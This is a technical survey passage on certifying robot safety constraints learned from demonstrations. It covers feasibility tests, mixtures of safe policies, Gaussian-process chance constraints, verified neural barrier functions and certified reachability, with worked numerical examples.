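In the second experiment, an arm had to reach around a shelf that two demonstrations had only partly revealed. Its plan avoided the uncertain region around the shelf, but the arm hit a box on the lower shelf. The assumed form allowed only one obstacle, so the belief gave this second one zero probability. After the collision, no single box could explain both the demonstrations and the contact, so the learner switched to two boxes, and the next plan reached the goal. The joints turned through 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24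 for a similar planner without demonstrations or an assumed form, and 143.31 for an optimistic planner that ignored the uncertainty.

The update after a contact took 30 minutes, because the sensor showed only that at least one of 300 points on the hand was touching something. An update from a laser range sensor (lidar) scan with 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because each point's label was known.

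The third experiment combined the belief with a guarantee against collisions. A quadrotor with a lidar range of two metres flew through a maze with five obstacles that had been learned only roughly from demonstrations. The planner allowed it to head for an undecided state only if the lidar would observe that state in time to brake. For each such state, the planner also computed a braking path that started two time steps earlier and stopped the quadrotor without entering any state that might be unsafe. The quadrotor never collides under the simplified dynamics used for planning, provided that sensing is exact.

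A planner restricted to certified states also reached the goal, but its squared control inputs summed to 6.29, compared with an average of 1.28 for the belief-based planner. The belief-based planner used less control effort because it could take a shortcut that was probably open and turn back if it wasn't. This strategy only works for constraints that a sensor can detect in time. The quadrotor can detect a wall from two metres away with lidar, but no sensor can measure how close the bartender robot can come to a customer without bothering them.

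## Other ways to certify part of a learned safe set

The feasibility test certifies individual constraint states and assumes a shape for the constraint. Other methods certify policies, planned paths or whole regions of the robot's state space, and make different assumptions.

### Mixtures of safe policies

A policy is a rule for choosing the robot's next action from its current state, possibly at random. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) certifies policies without knowing what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. For example, drivers may have different destinations and prefer different speeds but obey the same rules.

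The method describes a policy π by its expected features μ(π). Each feature is the average total per run of a measurable quantity, such as the time a car spends close to another car. Later time steps count for less, which keeps the totals finite. The method assumes that every safety limit is linear in these features, so limit j has the form φⱼ·μ(π) ≤ ξⱼ. The weights φⱼ, the thresholds ξⱼ and the number of limits are unknown.

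Suppose π₁ and π₂ are safe. Before each run, the robot follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise. The expected features of this mixture are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), so for every limit j

φⱼ·μ(mixture) = λφⱼ·μ(π₁) + (1 − λ)φⱼ·μ(π₂) ≤ λξⱼ + (1 − λ)ξⱼ = ξⱼ.

The mixture is therefore safe, and the same argument works for any number of policies. Any other policy with the same expected features as the mixture is also safe, even if it is deterministic. The learner can thus certify every policy whose expected features lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated policies' expected features.

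The proof doesn't use the demonstrators' rewards or assume that they performed well, so a clumsy demonstration is as useful as a perfect one if it is safe.

In an example with illustrative numbers, two bartender policies are compared on two features. The first is the seconds per serving that the hand spends within half a metre of the customer, and the second is the seconds per serving that the glass is tilted by more than 5 degrees. Policy A averages (4, 0) and policy B averages (0, 6), so a robot that uses each for half of the servings averages (2, 3). If the unknown limit is that the two features may add up to at most 6, then A, B and the mixture are all safe, with totals of 4, 6 and 5. A new policy that spends 2 seconds near the customer and 3 seconds tilting the glass in every serving has the same averages as the mixture, so it is certified too.

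A policy with average feature values (1, 3) isn't certified, although it spends less time near the customer than the mixture does and no more time tilting the glass. The unknown limit could require 3 times the first feature plus 2 times the second to be at least 12. A and B would meet that limit with exactly 12, but the new policy would violate it with 9. An engineer who knows that reducing either feature never makes a safe policy unsafe can still certify the new policy.

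Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can safely certify more from the same information, because for any policy outside the convex hull, all the demonstrated policies satisfy some set of limits that it violates. El-Yaniv and Wiener's result for classifiers that must never err has the same form.

#### Averages and features

These certificates cover averages over many runs, not individual states. For example, a policy certified to spill at most one drink per hundred servings on average may still spill a drink.

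Certification can strictly rule out an event if one of the features measures it. Suppose a feature measures the time the glass spends tilted beyond 8 degrees. If no demonstrated policy ever tilts it that far, the expected time is zero for every demonstrated and certified policy. Since time can't be negative, a certified policy never tilts the glass beyond 8 degrees. If each state has its own feature, certified policies can enter only states that some demonstrated policy enters, much as a grid learner can certify only the cells that demonstrations crossed.

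The features matter as much as the shape used in the feasibility test. Suppose one policy passes a pillar on the left, with an average sideways position of −1, and another passes on the right, with an average of 1. If sideways position is the only feature, a policy that drives straight into the pillar has the same expected feature value, 0, as an even mixture of the two safe policies, so the learner wrongly certifies it. The proof fails because hitting the pillar isn't a linear function of the average position.

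The learner also needs accurate averages. One recording is enough if the robot always starts in the same state and nothing is random, but otherwise the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Suppose there are two limits and five policies, each step costs between 0 and 1, and each step counts 10 percent less than the one before. By a standard bound on sampling error, about 1,060 recordings of each policy ensure, with 95 percent probability, that no certified policy exceeds a limit by more than 0.5. (The theorem in the paper gives about 212 for two features, but its proof leaves out the squares in the inequality it cites.)

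#### Results in grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested the method in 10 × 10 grids with unknown limits on how often the robot could visit ten of the cells. The method's policies were consistently safe, while several versions of inverse reinforcement learning produced unsafe ones.

A learned reward can fail here whatever its size. For example, suppose a robot must choose between two routes and may use each at most half the time. The only safe policy is to choose each with equal probability. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must assign both routes equal value, so always taking the same route is also optimal, even though it is unsafe.

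In a driving simulator, the researchers learned limits from left and right turns at an intersection and then planned for a car that had to go straight. The car stayed safe, whereas with the reward-based method it often violated speed limits and safe distances. The new method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. With fewer, the optimizer sometimes found no policy in the certified set, and the car then stopped before the intersection.

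The certified set is safe even if the demonstrations aren't optimal, but optimal demonstrations help it grow. If the demonstrators' rewards are linear in the features and come from the same distribution as the new task's reward, each optimal demonstration is typically at a corner of the true safe set. For a set with four corners, the paper's bound gives 146 demonstrations for a 90 percent chance that the certified set contains the best safe policy for the new task.

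### Constraints with a mean and an uncertainty

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* replaces the assumed shape with a probability distribution over constraint functions g. An engineer chooses a prior mean for g at every state and a prior covariance for every pair of states. The covariance is usually high for nearby states and close to zero for distant ones. Given the data, the model provides a normal distribution for g(k) at each state k. The mean is the best estimate of g(k), and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. State k is safe if g(k) ≤ 0, so the distribution also gives the probability that k is safe.

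On the track, let the prior mean be 0, the prior variance 1 and the covariance of two states at distance d equal to exp(−d²/2). Suppose the demonstrations show that the boundary is at 3 and that g rises there with slope 1. At a distance r to the left of 3, the model then gives

- mean = −r exp(−r²/2);
- variance = 1 − (1 + r²) exp(−r²).

The state 2.5 is safe with probability 99.7 percent, and the state 2 is safe with probability 88 percent. The data have almost no effect at 0, where the probability is 51 percent. If the learner instead assumed a single unsafe interval, the same boundary point would prove that everything up to 3 is safe.

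#### Boundary points from the KKT conditions

The method gets its data from locally optimal demonstrations without assuming a shape. For each recorded instant, it solves a linear program to check whether the known constraints alone can satisfy the stationarity condition. If they can't, the demonstration must touch the unknown boundary at that instant. The method then solves further programs to find the gradient of g at each boundary point and to discard points where the gradient's direction is ambiguous.

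The KKT conditions determine each gradient only up to a positive factor, which may differ between points. The researchers accept this because the factor doesn't change the boundary's direction, but it can change the probabilities. If the learner recorded a slope of 2 instead of 1 on the track and kept the same prior, the probability that state 2 is safe would rise from 88 to 99 percent.

#### A chance-constrained plan

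A chance constraint requires a plan to be safe with at least a stated probability, such as 90 percent. The planner grows a tree of possible motions from the start and adds a new state only if the whole path to it meets this requirement. It has to consider the states together because small risks can accumulate. If 30 states each have a 99 percent chance of being safe and the risks are independent, the path has only a 74 percent chance of being safe. The path is safer if the risks are closely correlated, and the planner can use the covariances to calculate how much safer.

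The researchers tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to avoid a tree-shaped obstacle. Using only its mean, the Gaussian process wrongly marked 0.6 percent of states as safe and 0.7 percent as unsafe. A safety margin of two standard deviations reduced the states wrongly marked safe to 0.004 percent but increased those wrongly marked unsafe to 31 percent. The older KKT method with six boxes wrongly marked 15 percent of states as safe. When the obstacle consisted of two boxes and the older method was given this information, it made no errors, while the Gaussian process wrongly marked 3.2 percent of states as safe.

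The planner used a threshold of 90 percent. All eleven plans that the paper shows for a car and for the tree satisfied the true constraint, but eleven plans are too few to check the 90 percent figure.

#### When the prior is wrong

The stated probability is correct only if the true constraint is a random draw from the chosen Gaussian process. Suppose the track has the second unsafe interval from earlier, between 0.5 and 0.7, which no demonstration revealed. With the prior above, the probability that state 0.6 is safe is 55 percent, so a planner with a 90 percent threshold avoids it. If the covariance faded over twice the distance, the same data would raise that probability to 96 percent, and the planner would accept this unsafe state.

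In practice, the learner adjusts such distances to fit the data, but boundary points around one obstacle contain little information about obstacles elsewhere. The prior mean also affects predictions far from the data. If it is 2 standard deviations below zero, every state there has about a 98 percent prior probability of being safe.

The prior can also favour the wrong kind of boundary. The covariance in these experiments favours smooth functions, and the model made errors near the sharp edges of the box obstacles. A wrong prior does less harm when it makes the model too uncertain, because the planner then only takes unnecessary detours.

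### Neural networks proved to be barrier functions

Formal verification starts from a different place: someone supplies the safe set, and a computer proves that the robot can stay inside it. The proof often uses a barrier function. Suppose the controller is fixed, so that each state x leads to a known next state f(x). A function B is a barrier function if, for some number α ≥ 0,

B(f(x)) ≤ αB(x) whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

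If B(x) ≤ 0 now, the right-hand side is at most 0, so B is also at most 0 at the next step and at every later one. A robot that starts in the region where B ≤ 0 therefore never leaves it, and stays safe if the region lies inside the safe set.

For example, suppose a controller on the track halves the robot's distance from position 1 at every step. Let B(x) = |x − 1| − 1, which is at most 0 when x is between 0 and 2. At the next step B equals |x − 1|/2 − 1. This is less than half the current value of B, which is |x − 1|/2 − 1/2, so the condition holds with α = 1/2, and a robot that starts between 0 and 2 stays there.

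Engineers often train a neural network to act as B, but training only checks the condition at sampled states. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, search for a region where a given network provably satisfies it. Their algorithm has two steps:

1. It divides the safe set into boxes and uses CROWN, a tool that bounds a network's output over a box of inputs, to find the boxes where the condition holds. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the box and tries again.
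2. It starts at a state where B is negative and traces the connected region where B ≤ 0, checking that this region stays within the boxes from the first step.

The second step is possible because the network has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many pieces with flat boundaries and is linear on each, so the algorithm can move from piece to piece by solving small linear programs. Because the robot moves in discrete steps, the algorithm must also rule out that it could jump to a separate region where B is negative. It checks a surrounding cube large enough to contain every possible next state.

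The algorithm is sound but may fail to find a region even if one exists. It succeeded for an inverted pendulum in about 9 seconds and for a bicycle model with three state variables in about 18 seconds. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a quadrotor with 12 would be far harder.

In both cases, the dynamics model was also a neural network, trained on 2,000 sampled transitions. The proof covers this network, not the equations it approximates or a physical pendulum. To cover a real system, an engineer would need to bound the network's prediction error and require B to be far enough below zero at each predicted next state to allow for that error.

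### Error bounds for learned reachable sets

Reachability analysis determines whether any controller could keep the robot out of a given unsafe set for a limited time, whereas a barrier function certifies one controller. The value function V gives, for each starting state, the robot's smallest signed distance from the unsafe set during that time if it steers as well as possible and disturbances are as harmful as possible. States with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, where no controller can guarantee that the robot avoids the unsafe set during that time.

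A neural network can approximate V in more dimensions than a grid can, but its errors may move the edge of the tube. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, bound these errors. The exact V satisfies a known differential equation and equals the signed distance at the final time T. If the network's error at time T is at most ε₁ and its violation of the equation is at most ε₂ everywhere, then at any earlier time t

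|V_network − V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

The second term grows with the remaining time because the violation can accumulate. If ε is the whole bound, every state where the network's value is above ε is outside the tube, and every state where it is at most −ε is inside. States in between are undecided. The checked region must contain every state the robot could reach in the remaining time; otherwise, an error outside it could affect the result.

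The researchers use dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, to prove the two bounds by searching for a time and state that violate either one. If dReal finds no counterexample, both bounds hold. It may report a false counterexample because it tolerates small numerical deviations. When it reports a counterexample, the researchers train the network further on nearby states and run the search again.

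Solanki and colleagues demonstrated this on a point mass with controlled acceleration, using a network of only 16 neurons to compute the states it could reach. The solver, dReal, took 23 minutes to certify an error bound of 0.30. It then refuted a bound of 0.27 in 22 seconds, but certified it after the network was trained further. The best certified bound was 0.243, which took 92 minutes. This is still a wide margin, because the function that defines the initial set falls only from 0 at the set's edge to −0.5 at its centre. Solanki and colleagues note that dReal limits the size of the network in practice.

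### Keeping to a constraint learned from demonstrations

Neither form of verification can show that a learned constraint is correct. A solver could prove exactly which states the network trained by Counterfactual KKT accepts, but it would need the true constraint to prove that those states are safe.

The feasibility test can supply the safe set that the algorithm of Vaisi and colleagues needs. An engineer first uses the test to extract a certified safe box, then gives the box to the algorithm. If the algorithm finds a region, that region lies inside the box and therefore inside the true safe set.

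On the track, the feasibility test certifies the positions from 0 to 2, and the barrier function proves that the controller keeps the robot there. The robot therefore never enters the unsafe interval, even though the learner hasn't determined exactly where that interval begins.

The box may have fewer dimensions than the robot's state. If it restricts only position, the engineer has to add velocity limits so that the barrier function can account for momentum. For the bartender, a box of hand poses becomes a curved region of joint angles, but the algorithm requires a safe set with flat faces, so the engineer would need to find a flat-faced region inside the curved one.

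Reachability analysis doesn't require flat faces. To compute the tube of the region outside the certified safe set, the engineer can train a network to approximate V, as described earlier, and allow only states where the network's output is above ε. From each of these states, some controller can keep the robot in the certified safe set until time T. In both combinations, the result is wrong if the original safety certificate is false, so all the assumptions of the feasibility test still apply.

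### Comparison of the certificates

"Certain" in this table means that the result follows by proof if the assumptions hold.

| Method | What it certifies | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility test | Constraint states or boxes, as safe or unsafe | The constraint has the assumed form, demonstrations are safe, and every path recorded as unsafe really is (or the KKT conditions hold) | Certain |
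| Mixtures of safe policies | Policies, on average over runs | Demonstrated policies are safe, and limits are linear in known features | Certain with exact averages, probabilistic with estimated ones |
| Gaussian process | A planned path, at the checked states | The true constraint is a draw from the model, demonstrations are locally optimal, and the cost and dynamics are known | Probabilistic |
| Verified neural barrier function | A region that the robot never leaves under a fixed controller | The safe set is given, and the network model of the dynamics is exact | Certain |
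| Certified Approximate Reachability | States from which the robot can, or cannot, be sure of avoiding an unsafe set for a limited time | The unsafe set, the dynamics and the range of disturbances are given | Certain, with undecided states near the edge of the tube |
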